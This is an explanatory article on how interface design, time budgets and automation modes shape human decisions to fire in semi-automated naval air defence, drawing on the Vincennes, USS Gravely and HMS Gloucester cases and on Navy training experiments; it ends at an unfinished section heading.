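# Interface Design and Decision Time in Semi-Automated Naval Air Defence

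## How a warship defends itself against air attack

Naval air defence means finding the aircraft, missiles and drones that approach a ship, working out which of them are attacking, and stopping those before they hit. On a modern warship, computers do much of this work. They steer the radar, track each object it finds, and can aim and launch missiles at several attackers at once. A human supervisor, usually the captain or an officer acting in the captain's name, approves or stops an engagement. The U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers use a system of this kind called Aegis. The TWZ news report *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes Aegis as a centralised, automated system for command and weapons control.

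### The combat information centre

The watch team directs combat from the combat information centre, a dim room full of screens inside the hull. Small ships have one too. European Security & Defence's *Pressure points* (2026) describes a NATO simulator in Crete that reproduces the rooms of vessels from patrol boats to frigates. An American watch usually has 10 to 20 sailors, according to Ziezulewicz's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (2025). More people work in the room at battle stations. The cruiser USS Vincennes had about 35 there when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. In the same article, a former Aegis commander gives typical ages of 21 for the main radar's operator and about 27 for the tactical action officer.

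The captain is responsible for the ship and comes to this room in a fight. The tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons and defence on the captain's behalf. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* says in its lesson on the room that this officer usually has authority to release weapons. The anti-air warfare coordinator runs the air battle, combining the operators' reports into a picture of the situation and recommending what to do. Below the coordinator, the identification operator works out what each aircraft is. On Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons, so the people who knew most about an aircraft had to persuade one of them.

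Each operator sits at a console. When the operator selects an object, a small text display called the console read-out shows its range, speed, altitude and other data. Large screens on the wall show everyone the same map. Vincennes had four, each 42 inches square. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), they showed the area from above at scales from 8 to 2,048 nautical miles, with a symbol for every object, a line for its course and speed, and room for a 24-character label. They could not show altitude as it changed, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to read a console or ask.

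Senior officers get much of their information by voice. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that everyone wears a headset, typically with one voice circuit in each ear. Vincennes reserved one internal circuit for the captain and senior coordinators, but other operators had joined it on the day of the shootdown.

A data link (Link 11 in 1988, Link 16 now) automatically shares the picture between ships, so a ship can display an aircraft that its own radar has never detected. The link also carries identity labels. One ship usually acts as air defence commander for the group, and the ships have to agree on what each object is. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that an order over Link 16 can force an identity onto an object even when someone else disagrees. Correct and incorrect labels both spread quickly this way.

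### From first echo to interception

Suppose that an aircraft which nobody on board expects takes off from a nearby coast and flies towards the ship.

A ship first detects an aircraft by its radar echo or, sometimes, by the aircraft's own transmissions. In *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a training scenario for American fire-control sailors, the fight begins with an alarm on the electronic warfare receiver, which detects such transmissions. Detection is the most automatic step in the chain, but people choose the sensor settings that determine what appears on the screen, and a real attack can be missed at this stage, before anyone has made a decision about it. In the Red Sea, when there is sand in the air, radars produce false returns that look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The former destroyer captain worried that crews who delete such clutter all day "could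 end up dropping a missile".

The computer joins successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one object, and gives it a number. The team attaches everything it learns about the object to that number, so mixing up two numbers is dangerous. When a drone and a friendly jet fly at a similar bearing and range, the same officer said, operators or radars can "swap tracks", and each object is recorded with the other's history. Crews guard against this by selecting the track, checking it and querying it again, which he called hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen plus missiles and drones.

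The next step is identification, which is only partly automated. The computers on Vincennes sent out identification queries once a minute. They also labelled distant unidentified objects "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Neither an ordinary airliner nor a fighter on a slow approach meets those criteria, so people had to settle most of the difficult cases. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

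To identify an aircraft, the identification operator has airline schedules, known air routes, radio signals and the place where the track began. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from take-off. The place of take-off is good evidence when only fighters use the airfield. But airliners and fighters shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas in Iran, and air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, so taking off from there or flying inside a corridor did little to identify an aircraft. American instructions in the Gulf in 1988 were to classify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until there was evidence to clear the aircraft.

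The team must also judge what the aircraft is about to do. The American rules required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and fired, except where the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, so a team could fire on an unidentified aircraft because of how it behaved. The software raises alerts at preset distances (on Vincennes, for inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 miles away and again between 15 and 30), but a person has to interpret the heading, speed, altitude and response to radio warnings.

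The American instructions listed further steps for when an aircraft did not answer the radio: locking on with the fire-control radar, training the guns, firing flares, flashing lights and firing warning shots. A fighter pilot can recognise a radar lock as a warning, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect one. An airliner would therefore keep flying straight, as would an attacker who chose to ignore the warning.

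Once the team decides to act, the computer works out where an interceptor could meet the target and whether a given weapon can reach that point. The tactical action officer chooses the weapon and authorises its release. On Vincennes, the captain turned a key to give consent. In some operating modes, the system can fire without it. After the attempted interception, the radar shows whether the track has vanished, slowed or kept coming. Someone then has to decide whether a falling object is wreckage or still a missile, and whether to fire another interceptor at it.

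### Why a radio query can confirm a friend but not an enemy

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Armed forces introduced it in the Second World War, when the reply appeared on radar as an extra pulse and operators took an echo without one to be hostile. IFF now has several modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military, Mode 3 serves both military and civilian aircraft, Mode C reports altitude, and Modes 4 and 5 are military and encrypted.

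A valid encrypted reply is close to proof that the sender is friendly, because an enemy does not hold the keys. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes a last query that a shooter can send just before releasing a weapon. It is meant to draw a reply from a friendly transponder even when the crew has left it on standby.

A missing reply to an IFF query is much harder to interpret. According to the air-warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, the aircraft may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. An airliner lacks the equipment to answer an encrypted military query, and an attacker does not answer either, so the query cannot distinguish between them. The fault can also be in the ship's own equipment. In 2024, the watch team on the cruiser USS Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF was failing.

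The unencrypted modes have a different weakness, because anyone can transmit on them. The Department of Defense investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft had replied on Modes 1, 2 and 3 and had at times followed commercial routes. In April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American units did not reply on any mode all day. A reply that matches a code known from enemy fighters adds to suspicion, but the Chairman, in his endorsement, called even that only one piece in the puzzle. An enemy has no reason to identify itself, so a ship's crew must judge whether an aircraft is hostile from evidence that innocent aircraft sometimes produce too.

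### Layers of defence

A warship defends itself against air attack in layers. If it sails with an aircraft carrier, fighters form the outermost layer and meet attackers beyond the range of the carrier's radar. A controller in the combat information centre of a cruiser or destroyer often directs them. The next layer is long-range missiles, such as the Standard Missile-2 that Aegis ships fire. Many ships also carry shorter-range missiles, and a deck gun can engage aircraft too. The captain or the tactical action officer can also order jamming or the release of chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws a missile away. The last layer is the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun such as Phalanx that can track and fire at an incoming missile by itself.

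The layers of defence interfere with one another. A missile crew that shoots early may hit the friendly fighters working in front of it. According to *Who Goes There*, when defensive fighters and missiles are used together in one area, the danger to friendly forces is the main limit on tactics.

Waiting also leaves fewer layers of defence to use. As an unknown aircraft flies closer, the team can observe more but has fewer chances to shoot. According to the Chairman's endorsement, the captain of Vincennes had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, to keep what the Navy calls fire depth (room for another shot) and to stay outside the range of the Maverick missile that an Iranian fighter might carry. A captain who waits too long still has the close-in gun, but relying on it leaves almost no room for judgement, and the gun may not be ready. On Vincennes, one of the two close-in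 guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with its hold-fire on.

### Two ways to be wrong

The team can make two kinds of error: a false engagement, which is firing on an object that is not an attacker, and a missed engagement, which is failing to fire in time on a real one. Both happened in the Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft that attacked it by mistake. American commanders then received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In July 1988 Vincennes destroyed the airliner. The revised rules made a false engagement more likely, and an operator on Vincennes also wrongly reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

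A team that fires more readily on the same evidence misses fewer attackers but shoots at more harmless aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 tracks approach, 20 of them attackers, and the team combines its evidence on each track into a single suspicion score. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the average attacker scores three standard deviations above the average harmless track. If the team fires on every track more than 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, it shoots at about 6 harmless aircraft and misses about 6 attackers. If it lowers the threshold to 1.5, it misses only about 1 attacker but shoots at about 65 harmless aircraft.

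Better evidence eases the trade-off between false engagements and missed attackers. If improved sensors, displays or checks push the two averages four standard deviations apart and the bar stays at 2.5, the team makes about 6 false engagements and misses about 1 attacker. *Who Goes There* could therefore argue that better identification protects friends and also lets a force attack faster.

Where the bar should stand depends on the harm that each error does. Write p for the probability that the object is an attacker, F for the harm of a false engagement and M for the harm of a missed one, and assume that a shot always stops its target. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Holding fire has an expected harm of p × M. Firing is the less harmful choice when

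p > F / (F + M).

If a missed engagement does twice the harm of a false one, the threshold for firing is a one-in-three probability that the object is hostile. A captain who follows this rule will knowingly fire on some objects that are more likely innocent than not. That is hard to accept, but it follows from counting the lives on the ship together with the lives in the air. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, took a similar view of friendly fire. It held that the aim should be to minimize casualties while achieving the military objective, even though sparing friends and attacking a dangerous enemy are conflicting goals.

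The value of p also depends on what else is in the sky. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre. The last confirmed Iranian air force attack on a ship had come five months earlier. When harmless aircraft outnumber attackers so heavily, even reliable evidence will occasionally make an airliner look hostile. In a drone and missile raid on a carrier group, a larger share of contacts are hostile, so a team that applies the habits of one setting to the other will require too much or too little evidence.

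A human supervisor can change both counts, in either direction. Such a person may stop a false engagement that the system was about to begin, or order one that the system would not have started. The same person may catch an attacker that the software ignored, or hesitate until a good shot is gone. Compared with the system acting alone, when does a supervisor reduce total harm? In the symbols above, the condition is

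F × (false engagements prevented − false engagements added) > M × (missed engagements added − missed engagements prevented).

A list of accidents is not enough to fill in that inequality, because an accident report shows only what the people and the machine did together. Working out what the machine would have done alone requires recorded sensor data, the rules stored in the software, or experiments that run the same attack with and without a person in charge.

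## How many seconds the supervisor has

A supervisor must give the order to fire well before the attacking missile would hit, because the system needs time to track the target and launch, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. The seconds left for the human to decide are the time budget. Decision latency, the time from the first usable information on a track to the order to fire or hold fire, must fit within that budget. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that exceeds the budget misses the engagement, even if its judgement is good.

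### Working out the time budget

Against a missile that flies just above the sea, the curve of the earth decides when the clock starts. The ship's radar normally cannot see the missile until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in air, is

R = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where R is the range in kilometres at which the radar first has a clear line to the target, h₁ is the height of the antenna in metres and h₂ is the height of the target in metres. With an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, R is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

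Now let the missile fly straight at the ship at speed v. The interceptor flies at an average speed u and is to meet the missile at a distance D from the ship. Tracking and launch take s seconds. The time budget is then

T = (R − D)/v − D/u − s.

The first term is the missile's flight time from the horizon to the meeting point, and the second is the interceptor's flight time to that point. The following values are illustrative and describe no particular ship or weapon. D is 5 km, u is 900 m/s and s is 10 s. A missile at 300 m/s takes 75.5 s to reach the meeting point from the horizon. Subtracting 5.6 s for the interceptor and 10 s for the system leaves about 60 s. A missile at 850 m/s covers the same distance in 26.6 s, which leaves about 11 s. The faster missile travels at less than three times the speed of the slower one but leaves the supervisor less than a fifth of the time, because the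 interceptor and the system still need 15.6 s.

Allowing for a second shot leaves the supervisor less time to decide. Suppose the crew needs 5 s to see that the first interceptor has missed and to fire another. The first interceptor must then reach the missile 10.6 s before the missile is 5 km from the ship. The slower missile is 8.2 km away at that point, and the supervisor has about 46 s to decide instead of 60. For the faster missile, the same calculation gives minus 9 s, so even instant approval would leave too little time for a second interception at 5 km. The ship would have to fire two interceptors together, committing both on the first judgement. If the track is a friendly jet, firing two also makes a hit more likely.

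The budget responds to the other inputs as follows.

| Change to the example | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 11 s |
| Antenna at 30 m instead of 20 m | 74 s | 16 s |
| Missile at 2 m instead of 5 m | 49 s | 7 s |
| Tracking and launch take 20 s instead of 10 s | 50 s | 1 s |
| Missile launched from a shore 15 km away | 18 s | none |
| Time kept for a second shot | 46 s | none |

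Distance from shore matters so much because a missile launched from a nearby coast starts inside the ship's horizon. Ousborne, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that hostile coasts and confined waters reduce warning time while adding clutter and civilian traffic. A crew near land therefore has more tracks to sort out and less time for each.

In some weather, layers of warm, humid air carry radar waves well beyond the horizon. An aircraft or another ship can also report a missile over the data link before the ship's own radar detects it. The target's height affects the warning time most. An aircraft at 3,000 m comes over the example ship's horizon at about 244 km, which gives the crew many minutes. The Vincennes crew had only a few minutes in 1988 because the airliner took off from a nearby coast.

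Preparation can reduce how much of the available time the system uses. According to the naval history site NavWeaps, the American warship USS Sterett fired two missiles almost immediately at what its crew identified as a Styx anti-ship missile off North Vietnam in 1972, because a fire-control radar already had a lock. If the crew had needed to find the missile with the search radar, plot it over several sweeps and hand it over to the fire-control radar, they could not have fired in time.

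### The parts of decision latency

Decision latency has four parts: noticing the track, checking what it is, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. An interface can shorten some of them much more than others.

Noticing ends when someone realises the track needs attention. A sound or a change on the screen can cut the time to notice from many seconds to one or two, as long as the crew still trusts the alarm.

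Checking usually offers the most time to save. On Vincennes, for example, a large display that plotted altitude over time would have saved officers a look at a console or a question to a colleague. NavWeaps' *Review of the Battle of Dong Hoi* describes operators of older electronic warfare equipment who identified a radar by listening to its scan and timing it with a stopwatch. A well-trained team did this in under twenty seconds. Twenty seconds is a third of the time available against the slower missile in the example and longer than the time available against the faster one. Software can compare a signal with a library much faster. But no display can make a pilot answer a radio warning sooner, and the crew has to wait for the reply or do without it.

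Deciding is harder for designers to speed up. A display can put the relevant evidence side by side, but designers often do not know which evidence that is. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, observes that designers may be told that the operator must protect an aircraft from threats, but not that the operator will do it by comparing the timing of the nearest threats with that of the nearest friendly interceptor. A crew can also make part of the decision before any track appears by agreeing what evidence will be enough to fire.

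Acting means giving the order and working the control. Clear labels and fewer steps save a few seconds. This helps most if the crew uses the time for checking, because a quicker control is also easier to operate by mistake.

Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, recalls that earlier Navy programmes tried to give commanders more time by making systems process, distribute and display information faster. The later work he describes also aimed to improve the quality of their decisions.

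Longer observation can also improve the decision, but it can take up the time needed for a second shot. In the example with the slower missile, a captain who wants to keep that shot gives up the last 14 s of observation, when the aircraft may turn away or answer the radio.

### The Red Sea and USS Gravely

American destroyers have faced this problem in the Red Sea since late 2023, when they began intercepting Houthi missiles fired from Yemen. Intercept range and missile speed give a rough estimate of how long the crews had. Four officials quoted in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* said that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h, or about 306 m/s, for Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2.

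If such a missile flew at 5 m towards the ship in the example, an intercept at eight miles would leave about 24 s for the human decision, or about 15 s if the officials meant nautical miles. Crews had longer if the missile flew higher or another unit had already reported it. They also spent some of their attention on false returns, such as those from airborne sand that appeared to move at 780 knots. If these were real missiles at 5 m, an intercept at eight miles would leave about 12 s, so a crew has about that long to recognise the sand.

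On 30 January 2024 a missile came much closer. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, said that the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m. local time and that the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, without injuries or damage. CENTCOM did not say how near the missile came, but officials told CNN that it came within a mile of the ship and that Gravely used its close-in weapon system, the first such use since the intercepts began. A senior defence official confirmed the close-in gun's role to Navy Times (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

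At Tollast's speed, a missile one mile away arrives in about 5 s. It would have flown from eight miles to one mile in about 37 s. Late detection, a slow decision or an interceptor that missed could each account for that interval. The official declined to say why the ship had relied on the gun instead of its longer-range weapons, but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) adds that CENTCOM did not specify whether Gravely was the target. A crew may reasonably take longer over a missile that seems to be heading for another ship.

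The Gravely case is a poor measure of how fast people decide, because at one mile a watch team has no time to notice, check and discuss anything. People can control the gun only beforehand, by choosing its mode and the conditions under which it may fire.

### Judgement under time pressure

People who decide sooner usually have less evidence and make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The example of 1,000 tracks, 20 of them attackers, shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that each second of watching adds an equal and independent amount of evidence. The distance between the average suspicion scores of attackers and harmless aircraft then grows with the square root of time. If 60 s of watching puts the averages three standard deviations apart, 11 s puts them only about 1.3 apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, a team with 60 s fires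 at about 65 harmless aircraft and fails to fire at about 1 attacker, while a team with 11 s fires at about 255 harmless aircraft and fails to fire at about 5 attackers.

Evidence at sea arrives less evenly. One valid encrypted IFF reply can settle an identification in a second, while another half-minute of watching an aircraft fly straight may add almost nothing. How much information a crew loses under time pressure therefore depends on which cues it skips. People in a hurry tend to look at fewer sources and give more weight to those they have already seen, so the order in which a display presents evidence can affect the decision.

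The time available may also change how supervisors decide. Klein (2008) describes the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's theory that the amount of information and time available determines whether people rely on familiar patterns or on analysis. Klein's own account, the recognition-primed decision model, came from studying fire commanders, who told him that they rarely compared options. An experienced commander recognised a fire as a familiar type and thought of an action that would probably work. He then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, he did it; otherwise, he adjusted it or moved on to the next action.

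In work published between 1993 and 1996, Kaempf and colleagues found the same habit in naval command centres when they analysed how captains and tactical action officers assess a situation. In 87 per cent of the information exchanges that went into these assessments, the officers matched what they saw to situations they had met before. In 12 per cent they built a new story to explain it. These figures do not measure how often the officers were right.

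Recognition is fast enough to use in the short time available, which is its great advantage over comparing options one by one. But Klein warns in *Sources of Power* that people who have built an explanation tend to explain away each piece of contrary evidence and lose track of how much they have explained away. They also check the explanation less carefully when time is short. A captain who recognises an attack in the first ten seconds may spend the next fifty interpreting everything else to fit that first impression.

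Klein also holds that experts need accurate and timely feedback to learn from experience. Air-defence crews seldom get it. Most of the aircraft they watch are harmless, and many encounters end without the crew learning what the other side intended. A crew can therefore become very good at recognising normal traffic while having almost no experience of a real attack. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (Freeman, 1998) proposes training naval officers specifically for novel or unexpected situations, using instruction, demonstration and practice.

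### HMS Gloucester and the Silkworm missile

The best-known case of a naval officer recognising an attack without being able to say how occurred off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions, with the British destroyer HMS Gloucester nearby. At about 5 a.m. Michael Riley, an officer watching Gloucester's radar, saw a blip come off the coast. It looked identical to the blips of American jets that had been flying back to their carrier over the same water, but Riley believed it was a Silkworm, an anti-ship missile. Gloucester fired two Sea Dart missiles, and one hit the target.

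The blog Last Stand on Zombie Island reproduces an Associated Press report from the time, in which the Royal Navy commander John Tighe said Gloucester fired less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the attack. Hampshire Prints' *Royal Navy* gives 89 seconds, which may include the time until the missile was destroyed. By Tighe's figure, the crew detected the attack and fired in less time than the slow-missile example allows for the human decision alone.

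Riley was right, but experts who replayed the radar tapes could not at first see how he had told the missile from a jet, Connors recounts in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*. Riley said that the missile was moving faster, but the tapes showed that he could not have measured its speed in the time he had.

Further analysis found that the Silkworm had first appeared on Riley's screen further out to sea than a jet would have. Echoes from the land formed a band of clutter along the coast, and an aircraft became visible only when it had cleared that band. The Silkworm flew lower than the jets and took longer to clear it. Because the missile appeared further out, it seemed to have covered more distance, and Riley experienced this as speed. He had watched enough returning jets to know where they normally appeared, though he could not have put that knowledge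 into words.

The cue he used was on the screen, but no read-out presented it as evidence. Software that removed the land echoes and showed each object only after confirming its track might have hidden the cue and made the missile and the jets look alike from the start.

Experience clearly mattered, and Riley's long watch over the returning jets is a more direct explanation than Gloucester's history in the Gulf. Hampshire Prints points out that the ship had worked there on and off since 1987, which gave its operations room staff four years to learn what was normal. But crews rotate, so the officer at the screen had not necessarily been there for all of that time.

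One success is not enough to judge how reliable such recognition is. Klein collected more than 120 cases in which an insight played a crucial part, so his collection will contain few officers who had the same feeling about a friendly jet and were wrong. To judge the method, one would need to know how often blips that Riley or his colleagues found suspicious turned out to be harmless. How much harm the shot prevented is also uncertain. According to the caption of a painting reproduced on the blog, flares and chaff had confused the missile, which crossed close behind Missouri before Gloucester shot it down. Riley could not have counted on that when he had to decide.

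### An experiment on stress and training

After the attack on Stark and the shooting down of the airliner, the U.S. Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress. One of the programme's experiments, whose results Green analysed, tested whether training could help teams work well under pressure. Twelve five-person teams, six in Monterey, California, and six in Newport, Rhode Island, acted as watch teams in a simulated Aegis combat information centre, with scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Each team played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before training and one of each afterwards. In the high-stress scenarios, contacts were more ambiguous and operators had more work.

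Four teams were controls and received no significant training. Four learned to recognise signs of stress, to help an overloaded colleague, and to pass on information before anyone asked for it, which reduces talk when time is short. The last four had the same training, and each team's tactical action officer also gave a short situation report every three minutes. Trained observers rated each team's performance from 1 to 7.

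The control teams gained 0.02 points on average between the first and second rounds. The trained teams gained 0.72, and those that also had the regular reports gained 0.83. After adjusting for the teams' starting scores, Green found a statistically significant effect of training (p = 0.011). He found no significant effect of stress (p = 0.40).

Green's analysis could reliably detect only a large effect of stress, so the second result doesn't show that stress did no harm. The analysis compared 12 high-stress scores with 12 low-stress scores, with a residual variance of about 0.51, which gives a standard error for the difference of √(0.51 × 2/12), or about 0.29 points. The difference had to reach about 0.6 points to be significant. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the true effect had to be almost 0.9 points, larger than the average gain from training. The observed difference was about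 a quarter of a point, which is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one.

The evidence for training is weaker than its p-value suggests. Each team supplied two of the scores after training, and the analysis treated them as independent, although there were only four teams in each condition. The teams with regular reports had also started more than a point ahead of the others. Different observers rated the two sites, and Green himself questioned whether some of the differences came from the observers. Comparing each team's high-stress score with its own low-stress score would probably have been a more sensitive test of the effect of stress, because it removes the differences between teams.

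The scenarios also may not have produced the relevant kind of stress. Green, a naval officer, thought that no experiment could reproduce what a crew feels at sea, where a single unknown aircraft on a threatening course can be as stressful as a screen full of contacts. The experimenters varied workload and ambiguity but did not compare a 60 s budget with an 11 s one. They also did not set out to judge whether the teams' decisions were right, so a team could score highly for prompt reports and good teamwork while making a false engagement.

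The regular reports give everyone the tactical action officer's view of the situation, so operators need to speak up only when they have something that differs from it. Green warned that an operator who has just heard a senior officer call a track hostile may keep quiet about the one reading that does not fit. Green recommended training operators to disagree aloud, because the tactical action officer may not know what they have seen.

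## Operating modes and override controls

When a supervisor runs out of time, the operating mode determines whether the ship fires. In semi-automatic mode the ship needs approval to fire, so a delay can cause a missed engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it, so the same delay can cause a false engagement.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

In manual mode, people pick the target and the weapon and order each shot, while computers track and aim. In semi-automatic mode, the system also prepares the engagement but fires only after a human approves. In automatic mode, it fires on any track that meets preset criteria unless a human stops it. Many air-defence systems offer more than one of these modes. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives Aegis and the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system as examples.

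Aegis crews control the automation with preset rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Each rule specifies the conditions a track must meet and how the system then responds. For example, a crew might write a rule for any track within 30 km that flies below 300 m, approaches faster than 200 m/s and has given no friendly IFF reply. Other combat systems work in a similar way. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, describes people entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

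Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings on Aegis. In manual, sailors engage tracks themselves. In semi-auto, the computer works out how to hit the target, and an operator makes the final decision. The misleadingly named auto SM automates more steps, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Aegis fires by itself only in auto-special, and only on tracks that match the active rules.

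Auto-special moves the human decision earlier. An officer who activates a rule has in effect approved a shot at every track that matches it until someone switches it off. This uses none of the time budget when the missile appears, but the officer must judge a whole class of tracks without having seen any of them. Under the example rule, the system would not have fired on the airliner that Vincennes shot down, which was flying above 3,000 m, but it would fire on a damaged friendly jet returning fast and low with a dead transponder.

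Phalanx has its own radars and computer, so it can work without the rest of the ship's combat system. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires, follows its own rounds by radar and corrects its aim. It does not use IFF. Whether it engages an object depends on the object's motion, chiefly its speed, whether it is closing and whether it could still hit the ship. The gun also has a semi-automatic setting, called manual, in which it does everything up to a "recommend fire" signal and an operator has to press the button. In standby, the gun engages nothing. It was in standby on USS Stark when the Iraqi missiles arrived in 1987.

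### Rating the automation of each task

"Automatic" is a crude description of a system that does some tasks alone and shares others with its operators. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes rating automation from low to high separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

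The automation of decisions can be rated on a ten-level scale. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action, and at level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10, it ignores the human.

The American air-defence network SAGE, which began operating in the late 1950s, shows why separate ratings are useful. SAGE took in data from many radars, generated tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The operators then ordered the engagement (CNAS, 2021). SAGE automated much of the gathering and analysis of data but left the decision to people.

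The table places the shipboard modes on the same scheme. The ratings follow from the definitions and do not come from the 2000 paper.

| Mode | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | High | Medium | Low: people choose the target and weapon | Medium: people order the shot and the computer aims |
| Aegis, semi-auto | High | Medium to high | Level 5 | High after approval |
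| Aegis, auto-special | High | High for tracks that match a rule | Level 6 or 7, depending on the warning before launch | High |
| Phalanx, "manual" | High | High, but from motion only | Level 5 | High after approval |
| Phalanx, automatic | High | High, but from motion only | About level 7 | High |

The modes differ mainly in who decides, and very little in how they gather information. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the main radar has a capacity of more than 100 targets and searches, tracks and guides missiles simultaneously, which no crew could do by hand.

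Parasuraman and colleagues were cautious about automating risky decisions, because a person who no longer makes them may stop following the situation, trust the machine too much or lose the skill to take over. They accepted high automation where a human cannot respond in time, and gave the example of control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor without an operator's order. A missile one mile from a ship is a similar case, although firing a gun at the wrong object is more dangerous than shutting down a reactor on a false alarm, which is usually safe.

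Later experiments support the caution. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from helping to analyse information to choosing the action. In air defence, that is the step from showing which tracks are closing to proposing which track to shoot. Semi-automatic mode can therefore weaken the supervisor's grasp of the situation even though a human still approves every shot.

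### Approval before firing and veto during a countdown

In management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. In management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. In a survey published in 2000, Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots generally preferred management by consent, though high workload, time pressure and less critical tasks made management by exception more attractive to them.

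Pilots' preference for management by consent does not prove that it protects them. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter put 30 Boeing 757 pilots through eight simulated descents. Air traffic controllers sent instructions, and the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry them out. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation would carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the proposal, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposal through. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, above all when it did more than they expected.

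When a tactical action officer is asked to approve an engagement, the screen may name a track and a weapon without showing that the system has attached the wrong history to the track. Requiring approval then delays the engagement but adds little human judgement, because the officer can't see the error.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people each used all three modes to supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. Half of them had a decision aid that was always right, and the other half had one that was right 95 per cent of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two modes. Only six people used each version of the aid, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often supervisors catch rare errors. Operators of search drones can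 also usually delay a decision, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack.

The choice between approval and veto matters most for tracks that the supervisor has no time to judge. Suppose the system has prepared engagements on 25 tracks, and the supervisor judges 15 of them in time, all correctly, leaving 10 unjudged. In a raid where 20 of the 25 are attackers, about 8 of the unjudged tracks are attackers and 2 are harmless. The ship would fail to fire at the 8 attackers under approval, and would fire at the 2 harmless aircraft under veto. On a quiet day, when only 1 of the 25 is an attacker, the ship would on average fail to fire at 0.4 attackers under approval and fire at 9.6 harmless aircraft under veto.

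If a missed engagement is twice as harmful as a false one, approval causes 16 units of harm in the raid and veto causes 2. On the quiet day, approval causes 0.8 units and veto causes 9.6. In general, veto is less harmful when the probability that an unjudged track is an attacker exceeds F / (F + M), the threshold given earlier for a single decision to fire.

No mode is therefore safest in all conditions. A captain has the wrong default if the ship enters a missile raid in semi-automatic mode, or is still in automatic mode when airliners appear after the raid.

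The arithmetic assumes that supervisors use approval and veto equally well. Requiring approval loses much of its advantage if they approve by habit. A veto has no advantage if they object to every track they have not yet checked, because the ship then holds fire as it would while waiting for approval.

A countdown does not give the supervisor more time, either. It must end by the same deadline as a manual approval, which left the supervisor about 11 s against the 850 m/s missile in the earlier example. The countdown changes only what happens at that deadline, although a confident supervisor can end it sooner with a button for immediate approval.

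### What each stop control can still prevent

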